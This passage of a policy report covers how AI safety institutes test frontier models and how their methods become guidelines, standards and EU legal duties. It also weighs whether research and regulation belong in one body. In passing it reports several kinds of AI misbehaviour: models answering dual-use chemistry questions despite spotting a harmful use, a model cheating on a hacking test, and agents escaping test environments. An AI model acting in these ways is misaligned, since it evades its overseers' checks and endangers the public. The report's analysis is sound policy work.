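The Ada Lovelace researchers also warned that small changes to a product can override its safety features, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next. UK AISI faced this problem with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't check the final safeguards before release. The researchers wanted the institute to work with regulators in areas such as health and finance, and to have legal powers to demand access to models and block unsafe releases.

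Some of this has happened since 2024. The Systemic Safety Grants paid for research on AI in particular workplaces. UK AISI has also studied whether chatbots mislead voters, what tasks AI agents do, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. But its list of public work includes no framework for testing products with a health or financial regulator, and the institute still can't force companies to share their models.

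The institutes have good reasons to concentrate on severe risks. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung recalled the conclusion at Bletchley that powerful AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". When ministers founded UK AISI, they argued that developers were learning to build powerful systems faster than they were learning to make them safe, so the government first had to understand the most advanced ones. Some severe harms, such as a pandemic, can't be reversed, whereas a council can withdraw a bad housing chatbot and reconsider the applications. Few other bodies have both secret knowledge of weapons and early access to models, and an institute with about 100 technical staff couldn't test every product that uses AI.

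This is a strong case for letting one institute specialise, but a weaker one for leaving everyday products to other regulators without checking that they have the money, skills and access to test them.

Context also matters for severe risks, as UK AISI found when its first simulated company network had no defenders. The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument therefore applies to hacking tests as well as housing chatbots, and an AI safety institute could accept much of it without widening its remit.

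## How research turns into guidelines, standards and binding rules

A test for dangerous capabilities begins as one team's method, which nobody else has to use. Others may later turn it into a published guideline, then a formal standard, and finally part of a legal duty. Each step makes the method harder to ignore and usually harder to change.

| Stage | Example | Who decides | Time | Who can object | What happens to those who ignore it |
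|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory method | DualChem, a chemistry test | The testers | About 20 months | Anyone who reads the results | Nothing |
| Guideline | AI 800-1, on misuse | The US institute | More than two years, and apparently unfinished | Anyone, during a comment period | Nothing directly |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | National standards bodies | Several years | National delegations, and others through them | Nothing, unless a contract or law refers to it |
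| Legal duty | The EU's AI Act | EU lawmakers, then the European Commission | Two years from the law taking effect to enforcement | Companies and others during drafting; companies in court afterwards | Fines, or limits on selling the model |

The steps don't have to come in this order. The EU already requires developers to evaluate the most powerful models, although international standards bodies have worked mostly on vocabulary and management and much less on testing.

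### One team's method

DualChem is a recent example of a test at the earliest stage. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, developed it with the US institute and released it in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either harmless or harmful work, since much the same process might make a useful material or a dangerous one.

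Experts selected the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

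Scale also wanted to learn about *uplift*, the extra ability a person gets from using a model. A score of 67% is only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice might misunderstand a correct answer or might have found it in a textbook anyway. A direct test would compare novices who can use the model with novices who can only search the internet.

Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025, so their first benchmark took about 20 months. They chose the questions and decided how to mark the answers themselves. A chemist who disagrees with these choices can criticise them publicly but has no formal way to object. A developer that dislikes the results can ignore them.

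Scale keeps DualChem's test data private because models do better on questions they have seen in training. Secrecy makes DualChem a better test but less suitable as a standard, since other testers can't repeat a test they can't see. A standard could instead set the procedure, such as how experts should check each question and how many attempts a model gets, while each institute keeps its own questions secret.

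### AI 800-1, the guideline on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is the closest the US institute has come to a general procedure for dangerous capabilities. The institute's staff wrote the guideline, and anyone could comment. NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and described its contents as voluntary best practices.

SIIA, an American software trade association, objected that the draft expected too much of the available science. It wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" where nobody could yet tell developers how to measure the risk. It also complained that the draft treated very different models alike. *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, from the think tank IAPS, proposed rearranging the guideline's seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training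 to analysis after an incident.

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute published a second draft in January 2025 with three new appendices, covering ways to measure misuse risk, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. It also adapted the advice for developers who release their models openly and added material for other companies in the supply chain.

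These changes match the complaints fairly well, though it's hard to credit any of them to a particular letter. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, including more detail on what to do at each stage of a model's life, but it still wanted the final version to address risk thresholds.

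The second draft also put more emphasis on *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. Suppose a novice can complete 6 of the 10 steps towards a weapon with a search engine, and 7 with the model. The marginal risk comes from that one extra step. This is a sensible way to avoid attributing risk to a model for information that is already widely available, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. If developers compare each new model with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single model looking dangerous.

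Comments had less effect on what the guideline covered. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, appreciated that the second draft was more explicit about its limited scope. The draft still gave developers no help with preventing bias or unlawful discrimination, which was reasonable for a guideline on misuse but left those problems to other guidance.

The consultation on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends there and lists no final version. AI 800-1 therefore seems to have remained a draft into late 2026, more than two years after it first appeared. The institute had released the second draft five days before Trump returned to office, and the new administration soon renamed the institute and changed its priorities. That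 may explain the delay, although guidelines can also stall for more routine reasons.

A draft can still have some influence. In 2025 NIST planned a series of "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST meant to base them partly on the draft of AI 800-1. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, so the draft's advice could eventually reach them through the overlays even though NIST had not finalised it.

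### AI 800-2 and the newer guidelines

CAISI, as the US institute was then called, released a second guideline, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers *automated benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks that software can give to a model and mark without a person. It explains how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. CAISI drew on its tests of American companies' models, so its own methods went fairly directly into the guideline.

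NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is intended mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. NIST also invited comments from people who only read the results, such as officials who buy software, and gave them 60 days to respond.

Princeton researchers sent NIST findings on the reliability of AI agents in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability matters because agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete a given task. An agent that always completes the same six tasks out of ten has the same average as one that completes each task six times in ten, but a company would find the first much easier to use safely. A coalition of civil rights and civil society organisations praised NIST's effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and suggested ways to expand it,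 in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

It is hard to tell what these comments changed. CAISI did not plan to publish the feedback, though it warned that emails might become public. There seems to be no revised version of AI 800-2, and the international network of institutes still linked to the initial draft when it cited the document in July 2026.

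On 24 November 2026 the institute, by then called CAISSI, released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier guidelines would have used "AI". The public has 90 days to comment, about three times as long as for the first draft of AI 800-1.

| Guideline | Subject | First draft | Comments | Apparent status in late 2026 |
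|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing misuse of powerful models | July 2024 | August to September 2024; January to March 2025 | Second draft, not finalised |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | January 2026 | Until 31 March 2026 | Initial draft, not finalised |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | November 2026 | Until 22 February 2027 | Open for comment |

Sixteen days before the uplift draft came out, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the institute no longer published its research, but it was evidently still publishing guidelines. Outsiders need both, because if the institute recommends a method without publishing its results from using it, they have to take the method's usefulness partly on trust.

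Politics can also affect what stays public, so NIST's technical staff don't have the final say on whether people can read the guidelines they write. In May 2026 the announcement of CAISI's new testing agreements disappeared from the government's website. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that this was because of sensitivities within the White House.

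UK AISI has started to issue similar advice. On 12 October 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported that the institute had published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. These gaps matter because a developer may change a model's safeguards after the last test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

Developers can ignore the British guidance without legal consequence. But UK AISI tests many of their models, so it can ask a company privately why it hasn't closed a gap. Publishing advice on how others should run tests also brings the institute a little closer to standards work, which was not one of its original functions.

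### When one model gets several scores

Before anyone turns a testing guideline into a standard, they need to know whether different teams get similar results when they follow it. The institutes created an international network partly to work on this. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), members announced the network in Seoul in May 2024 and arranged to hold their first meeting in San Francisco that November. CSIS, an American think tank, hoped the members would agree on common definitions so that governments could set different limits but measure against them in the same way.

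In the network's first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. Because the testers in such exercises all examine the same model, any difference between their scores comes from their methods or from chance.

The difference can be large. Suppose three institutes give a model the same 100 questions about dangerous biology. The model gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and refuses to answer 15.

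| Institute | What it does with refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts them as wrong | 60 out of 100, or 60% |
| B | Leaves them out | 60 out of 85, or 71% |
| C | Rewords the questions until the model answers, and it gets 9 more right | 69 out of 100, or 69% |

If all three governments had a limit of 65%, the model would be acceptable to one and too dangerous for the other two. None of the institutes made a mistake. Institute A measured roughly what an ordinary user would get, while institute C's result is closer to what a determined attacker would get. OpenAI faced much the same choice with Astra's refusals on a laboratory test.

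The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) tells testers to mark every model's answers in the same way. Depending on the purpose of the test, they may still need to prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look worse than it is. Someone choosing between two chatbots might use identical prompts, while someone looking for the most a model can do should try several prompts and record what changed each time.

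Extra effort can also make a score too high. If testers keep adjusting their prompts to suit one set of questions, the improvement may not carry over to others, and the score can suggest an ability that the model mostly lacks. A rule that only told testers to try as hard as possible would address weak elicitation, which can hide a real ability, but not this kind of overfitting.

Marking creates further differences. Many automated tests use an AI model to mark open-ended answers, and the network advises checking a sample of the model's marks against human judgement. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever is easiest to mark automatically. For example, it is much easier for software to check whether the tested model named the right chemical than whether its plan would work.

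Even teams that agree on every mark can disagree about how certain the result is. In another document, AI 800-3, NIST compared ways of calculating this uncertainty, using 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. One statistical method, a generalised linear mixed model, can allow for some questions being harder than others. In many cases it estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A more precise estimate could decide whether officials treat a small gap between two models as real.

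Since the first joint tests, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It says it has refocused on the science of evaluation, and its July advice is mainly for independent evaluators, who will often have little money.

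That advice avoids most of the hard cases. It excludes tests of safeguards, studies of uplift, and tests of what a model tends to do without instructions. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, and it leaves the special problems of AI agents to other guides. Most of the evidence that has worried ministers in 2026 came from tests of agents and safeguards. The network may well have started with automated benchmarks because they are easier to agree on. That was sensible, but its members are still a long way from a common test for dangerous capabilities.

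### Developing a standard and setting one

Developing a standard means doing the research, trying out methods and drafting a text, while setting it means making that text official. For example, UK AISI could work out how many attempts a model needs before its score is reliable. A standards committee would then decide whether everyone who claims to follow the standard has to allow that many.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that institutes are well placed to help develop standards and might sometimes set standards themselves. They have technical staff inside government, already work with each other across borders, and can bring a country's AI experts together.

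The main international committee on AI standards belongs jointly to two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations have equal votes. ISO accepts only one body per country, usually a general standards organisation, so an AI safety institute would have to advise its national delegation or send an expert to a working group.

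Fort thinks such advice would be valuable because most delegations lack deep knowledge of AI. They have to consult people at home, and the best-informed often work for the companies that will have to follow the standard. Institutes could give the delegations independent advice, but only if the institutes are themselves independent of the companies, which is harder to assume while they rely on those companies for access.

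The process is slow. The committee works from proposals that its members have approved, so delegations don't take up a new subject as soon as the technology changes. The AI committee dates to 2017, according to the timeline in Schlenoff's 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its use of AI, followed in December 2023. Several more standards have come out since, but in February 2026 there was still no consensus standard for AI agents.

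Committees also usually revise a standard only every five years, although they can do so sooner. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double almost 13 times before the first scheduled revision, though it isn't safe to assume that this pace will continue.

Pillitteri of NIST conceded in May 2026 that the agency's standards can't keep pace with technologies such as AI, according to Washington Technology. The security guidance NIST was then preparing was meant to offer basic practices that companies could keep building on. This approach works quite well for advice such as "record every change you make to a test", which should still be good in 2030, but much less well for specific numbers.

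Setting standards quickly would also be risky, because a committee might settle on a method before the science is ready. Suppose a standard had required testers to allow 2.5 million tokens for each cyber task. A model might fail with that many tokens but succeed with far more. The developer could then truthfully say it had followed the standard, and its customers would probably be more reassured than they should be.

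Fort deals with this by asking whether a topic is mature, meaning there is enough evidence to standardise a method and perhaps enforce it. In 2024 NIST considered shared testing practices and incident response plans ready for standards work, but thought methods for explaining how a model reaches its answers needed more research. Testing looks less settled after a year in which agents escaped from test environments and models broke through simulated networks that their designers had expected to hold up. A committee could reasonably standardise now what testers must report, and wait before standardising how they run the tests.

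Fort also compares three groups of countries that could write AI safety standards, and rates each for speed, legitimacy and expertise.

| Who writes the standards | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and allied countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The US and China, perhaps with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
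| The full ISO/IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, made with almost no record to go on because institutes had done very little standards work by 2024. The argument for letting a small group of allies set thresholds is that they have similar values and attitudes to risk. But people in Brazil or India would use the same models without a say in the thresholds. The allies also looked less united after the 2026 dispute over British access to American models.

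Fort leaves governments free to use both AI safety institutes and the international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC. Allied institutes could quickly write a first version of a standard and later submit it to ISO and the IEC for wider agreement. Institutes could also publish standards free of charge, which would help small companies and universities in poor countries, whereas ISO and the IEC rely on selling theirs. But most institutes, including UK AISI, would need a wider mandate and more staff to do this work.

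On 1 December 2026, after UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister about AI risks, 10 Downing Street announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It isn't clear whether those details have appeared since.

The announcement said the standards were "for discussion", so UK AISI would develop them and other governments would decide whether to adopt them. The G20 is not a standards body and its agreements don't bind companies. If its members liked the proposals, they could take them to ISO and the IEC or write them into their own laws. Downing Street didn't say what the standards would cover, and it will matter a lot whether they describe how to measure a danger or set a limit on it.

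### How a voluntary method becomes binding

A voluntary method can become binding when a customer insists on it. According to NIST, the US institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support AI evaluation in federal procurement. If a government contract requires a particular test, a company can refuse to run it but loses the sale. The buyer decides how strict to be, and other customers may copy the requirement without studying it.

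A law can refer to a standard in the same way and apply it to every company in the market. For its AI Act, the EU had no mature standard for testing frontier models, so it asked instead for a *code of practice*, which explains in detail how companies can meet the law's general duties.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are strictest for those that could cause "systemic" risks, meaning serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 56 gave the EU AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have codes of practice ready on how developers should identify, assess, manage and report these risks, as CSIS explained six months before the deadline.

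Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive versions. The Commission published the final text in July 2025, about two months late. The process was still much faster than the one at ISO and the IEC, which took six years to go from forming a committee to publishing a standard on managing AI.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. A company that refuses must still evaluate its models and convince the AI Office in some other way that it complies, and it may face more questions from the office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

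An appendix to the safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. This turns familiar scientific ideas into legal expectations. *Internal validity* means that a score reflects what the test was supposed to measure, so a model that cheats on a hacking test shouldn't get credit for hacking skill. *External validity* means that the result holds outside the test. *Reproducibility* means that another team can repeat the work and get much the same answer.

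External validity will probably cause the most trouble. A developer could test a model on a simulated network with no defenders, as UK AISI did, and disclose that limit, but the AI Office might still not know whether the evaluation was good enough. There is no agreed standard, so the office's staff will have to use their own judgement.

They could look to the network, since the AI Office represents the EU there. CSIS thought in 2024 that this might happen and considered it a good reason for the US to take part, because European rules on frontier models mostly affect American companies. The American draft AI 800-2 has already shaped the network's advice, but there is no evidence yet that the AI Office has used that advice to judge a company's evaluations. If it did, an unfinished American guideline would help enforce a European law, even though the US institute's mandate includes opposing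 burdensome regulation abroad.

Each company that signs the Code has to write a safety framework with its own risk levels, explain why it considers them acceptable, and follow the framework. This is stricter than the purely voluntary policies that companies had before, because the AI Office can now challenge the explanation and say that a company's limit is too high. But the company still proposes the limit, and the Code doesn't set one level of acceptable risk for everybody.

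The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious problem, it can require changes or restrict the model's access to the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

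Losing access to European customers could easily cost the largest developers more than the fine. It would also hurt those customers, who may have built their own products on the model, so the Commission has a reason to try milder measures first.

It is unclear whether or how the Commission has used these powers in their first four months. It could have used the mildest ones, such as requesting documents, without the public knowing. Its early decisions will matter beyond the companies involved, because "external validity" is a vague requirement until a regulator that can impose fines says how much evidence is enough.

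## Should one body do the research and write the rules?

The EU AI Office can test a frontier model and help specify what its developer must do. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a developer that doesn't comply. UK AISI and the US institute can test a model and report what they found, but they can't order a company to do anything. Sensible people defend both arrangements, because research and rule-making have different requirements.

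### What each job needs

Researchers have to be candid about their mistakes and free to change their minds. UK AISI could revise its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks within about three months, without a hearing, because no company's legal duties depended on the figure. Researchers also need AI companies to cooperate willingly, since the company that built a model holds much of the information they want about it.

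People who enforce binding rules need settled criteria, so that a company can find out in advance what would break the law. They owe the company due process, which means a fair chance to see the evidence, answer it and appeal. They also need the power to block a model's release, even when the company has spent a fortune on the model and plans to release it within days.

Suppose a government bans the release of any model that completes more than 5 of 50 simulated hospital break-ins. Its testers then discover better prompts that add 4 to every model's score. A researcher should publish this finding straight away. But if a regulator started using the new prompts immediately, some models would become illegal even though they hadn't changed. If it consulted companies for six months first, it would spend those months approving models with a test that its own staff knew was too weak.

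### How each job can damage the other

Companies may tell an institute less if it can punish them. If UK AISI could fine OpenAI, for example, OpenAI's lawyers would probably want to check everything the company handed over. A legal power to demand documents only partly makes up for this, because the institute has to know roughly what to ask for.

This damage is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and companies have also been reluctant to cooperate with a body that has no power over them. In 2024 a committee of MPs said that the new British institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Araujo and colleagues note that the institute had denied similar press reports.

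A body that has already issued rules can also become biased against findings that contradict them. Suppose an institute has told developers that a model scoring below 30% on a biology test is safe enough, and its researchers then find that a model scoring 20% gives novices real help. To publish this, the institute would have to admit that it had let dangerous products through. That could lead its managers to believe, sincerely, that the study needs another six months of checking.

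Casework can also take up the scientists' research time. If each decision takes five technical staff two months, 12 decisions a year would occupy 10 people, which an institute with 100 technical staff could manage. But if every significant update to a model also needed a decision, bringing the total to 60 a year, they would occupy 50 people. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that how much research time is lost depends heavily on how often the law requires a new decision.

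Keeping the jobs apart causes a different problem because rules written without research go out of date. A law on political chatbots that covered only the largest models, for example, would not account for what UK AISI's researchers found about small ones.

### The case for keeping them apart

Araujo and colleagues argue for small, quick institutes partly on procedural grounds. The closer a body gets to decisions such as who receives public money, the more procedure it needs to keep those decisions transparent and fair. They think it "quite likely" that most institutes should stay clear of regulation, and they treat the EU AI Office as a product of the AI Act, not a model for others. This argument is better than the usual complaint that regulators are slow, because it accepts that they are often slow for good reasons.

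There is also a democratic argument. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must be made by a government that answers to Parliament.

However, separating research from rule-making works well only if another body has the power to act on the research. The threat of a future law encourages companies to cooperate now, and that threat would fade if a government permanently ruled out regulation.

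The British government has been moving slowly in the other direction. In October 2025 a peer asked whether UK AISI would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said the institute was committed to research and repeated that existing regulators should do most of the regulating. By August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several tests, Narayan was willing to consider a law requiring companies to have models tested before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

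Relying on existing regulators leaves a gap. In January 2026 the government said UK AISI's findings would inform these regulators' work, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. But Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom, which regulates communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, can't approve or refuse new AI products in advance. If UK AISI found a serious danger a week before a launch, it could tell either regulator, but neither could stop the launch.

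### The case for combining them

Few people can judge whether a test of a frontier model is any good, and AI companies already pay them far more than UK AISI can. A separate regulator would compete with the institute for the same people.

One body can also learn faster. A tester who sees a model cheat can propose a better criterion the next day, without writing a report for another organisation. The body is also more likely to keep important qualifications when it turns a finding into a limit. The people who ran UK AISI's first network test know why the finding about Mythos Preview included the phrases "at least" and "weakly defended", but a separate rule-writer might drop both.

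The last argument is about legal access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that UK AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anything will happen when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

But Parliament could give testers a legal right to see models without letting them write any rules, so the need for access isn't really an argument for merging the jobs. The shortage of experts is a reason to share staff and laboratories, but two separate bodies could do that too. The argument about learning is harder to answer, because information nearly always moves more slowly between two organisations than within one. However, a company will object to that speed if the criterion changes shortly before it launches a model.

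### What the British, American and European bodies show

In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with UK AISI but not with the EU AI Office, which was about to gain enforcement powers. This looks like good evidence for keeping research and rule-writing in separate bodies, because a company that avoids future enforcers would do the same.

There are several other explanations, though. UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models since at least 2024, had more hacking specialists, and worked with British intelligence agencies that are close to their American counterparts. Araujo and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the EU body was unlikely to do frontier testing by itself, given its money, talent and access to companies. Its enforcement powers began nearly two years later, so casework can't have been the reason.

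Differences in funding also make it hard to compare Britain and the US. UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's column *AI oversight*. That is roughly $88 million, nearly nine times what the US institute gets. The EU AI Office had €46.5 million in set-up funding, but it also has to oversee the rest of the AI Act. If the British institute publishes more research than the others, its budget could easily explain why.

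The American body is also a poor example of an institute without power behind it, because a developer in San Francisco has good reason to stay on good terms with the US government. UK AISI has much less of this leverage, as the 2026 dispute over access showed.

The comparison does at least suggest that an institute without regulatory powers won't necessarily stay candid or out of politics. The US institute has no such powers, but its priorities have shifted with the government's and it has stopped publishing its research. This counts against what Araujo and colleagues hoped, that staying out of regulation would protect an institute from politics.

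UK AISI has stayed further from rule-making, although 10 Downing Street now wants it to publish details of new international standards. It can't punish companies, but it still has to keep quiet about many of them because its staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, as the Mint column notes.

There is too little European evidence to draw firm conclusions, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. If a company gave the EU AI Office less information about a model than it gave UK AISI, after both had asked for the same things, that would be good evidence that enforcement harms research. Nobody has published such a comparison.

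### Nuclear power, air crashes, medicines and climate

Other fields have tried these arrangements for much longer. The example people cite most often in favor of separation is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed nuclear power, encouraged electricity companies to use it and licensed their reactors. In 1972 the commission's hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor after an accident showed that some of its own researchers doubted its safety criteria were good enough. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency.

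When Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but it gave the new regulator a research office of its own. That weakens the case for citing the split as a reason to separate research from rules. The lesson for AI is that a body shouldn't have to help an industry grow while deciding whether its products are safe. The US institute is at some risk of this, since its mandate includes defending American technology against foreign regulation. So is the EU AI Office, which opened with a unit for innovation alongside its units for safety and compliance. The nuclear comparison also fails because the American government had developed much of the technology itself, while AI companies know far more about their models than any institute does.

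Aviation separates the people who investigate crashes from the people who make the rules. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board works out why an aircraft crashed and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them. The main reason is that a bad rule or careless inspection might have helped cause the crash, and a regulator that investigated it would then be investigating itself.

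The safety board can legally demand evidence but can't write rules. The transport department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. American law keeps the board's conclusions about an accident's cause out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for an airline or manufacturer to be frank.

An AI institute could borrow all three of these arrangements. But crash investigators start work after something has visibly gone wrong, whereas pre-deployment testers have to persuade people of a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Crash investigators also send their recommendations to a regulator that can act on them, and Britain has no such regulator for frontier AI. The aviation model might therefore suit AI incidents better than pre-deployment tests. After the July 2026 cyber tests, UK AISI wrote the report on its own mistakes. The report was fairly frank, but an airline wouldn't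 be allowed to write the report on its own crash.

Medicines regulators do both jobs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says what evidence a new drug needs, examines that evidence and approves or refuses the drug. Britain's medicines regulator has run a research laboratory for biological medicines since 2013. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared AI with medicines during the committee's inquiry, according to Computer Weekly. She called medicines a big business capable of great good and great damage, and said no developed country would do without a specific regulator for them.

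Combining the two jobs works fairly well in drug regulation, partly because the drug companies run the trials. The regulator's scientists mostly check other people's evidence, so they are less invested in the result. But the problem of defending old decisions still comes up. In 2004 David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx, a painkiller the agency had approved that turned out to raise the risk of heart attacks. The FDA disputed his account.

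The comparison with medicines has two major weaknesses. A regulator approves a drug for a stated use, and the drug stays the same afterwards, whereas a frontier model has thousands of uses and its developer may change it next month. Drug regulators also rely on randomised trials, which scientists have trusted for decades, while AI testers still disagree about how to count refusals.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, says its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can report how much the world will probably warm if countries burn a given amount of coal, but it doesn't tell them to close their coal plants. The *International AI Safety Report* follows a similar rule.

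The IPCC's task is easier than a testing institute's in one respect, since it mostly reviews published studies and doesn't need oil companies' permission to get temperature data. Governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives the conclusions authority but lets diplomats argue over the wording. A testing institute would be foolish to copy this process, because a model could be on sale before governments had agreed on a summary.

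### Boundary organisations and honest brokers

Two ideas from the study of science and politics help explain what an institute could be if it is neither a university nor a regulator.

In a 2001 article, the American political scientist David Guston set out his idea of a *boundary organisation*, which stands between science and politics. It helps to create things that both sides can use for their own purposes. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. It also answers separately to each side, so neither can simply take it over.

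UK AISI fits the first two quite well. A researcher can use its chart of cyber capabilities to test a theory about training, and a minister can use the same chart to argue for a bigger budget. Former academics and intelligence officials work together there. But the institute is more accountable to ministers than to other scientists. Ministers fund it, choose its remit and can rename it, while other scientists can only criticise the work it publishes.

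Guston's scheme also has two sides, but frontier AI has a third, the companies. They own the models being studied, pay the best salaries and can often decide who gets access to them.

The Health Effects Institute, a boundary organisation in Boston, has received about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and about half from the motor industry. When industry groups attacked two large studies that linked air pollution to early deaths, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings. Industry found this hard to dismiss because it had paid for half of the institute. Equal funding could help an AI institute in the same way, but OpenAI can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, whereas anyone can measure air pollution without the car makers' permission.

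Roger Pielke Jr., another political scientist, described four roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A *pure scientist* does research and leaves others to use it. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions from decision-makers. An *issue advocate* argues for one choice. An *honest broker* sets out the whole range of choices, with the likely effects of each, and leaves the decision to others.

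Suppose a minister asks whether a new model can break into hospital networks. The arbiter says it did so in 12 of 50 tests. The advocate says the government should block the model. The honest broker explains what would probably happen if the government blocked it, delayed it for three months, paid hospitals to improve their defences or did nothing.

UK AISI is mostly an arbiter. It went a little further in its November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister by warning about the current course, but the published sentences don't set out any choices. An honest broker would need to know how a delay would harm patients and businesses, as well as what the model can do. UK AISI's technical staff aren't experts on those harms, and Pielke thinks the role usually suits a committee with a wide mix of expertise better than a single expert.

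The idea also assumes the broker has no stake in the choice. An institute that needs companies' goodwill has a stake in whether the government makes access compulsory, and one whose budget grows with public alarm has a stake in that too. Pielke warns about "stealth" advocacy, in which people present a political preference as though science required it. An institute could reduce this risk by stating its own interest when it describes the choices. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also call UK AISI a possible "honest broker", but they use the term in a more diplomatic sense, meaning that Britain is neither the US nor China.

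### What people propose instead

The British proposals differ mainly in who would decide how much risk is acceptable and who could stop a company. California has gone further with private auditors.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets the limits | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access for UK AISI | UK AISI | Unchanged | Nobody, once the company has given access |
| Separate regulator | UK AISI and independent evaluators | Ministers | The new regulator |
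| Single AI regulator | The regulator | The regulator, within a new law | The regulator |
| Private auditors | Approved private organisations | The state | The state |
| Assurance market | Certified private firms, using UK AISI's tools | Customers and their contracts | Nobody, though customers can refuse to buy |

#### Legal access for UK AISI

The smallest reform would give UK AISI a legal right to test frontier models and change nothing else. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in the British system. With this right, the institute would no longer have to stay on good terms with a company to see its next model, so its staff would have less reason to soften a finding.

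Companies might hand over only what the law required and stop volunteering anything more, such as a call from an engineer who has noticed something odd. Parliament could limit this risk by copying aviation. It could, for example, ban fining a company on the basis of what it tells UK AISI during a test, unless people are in immediate danger.

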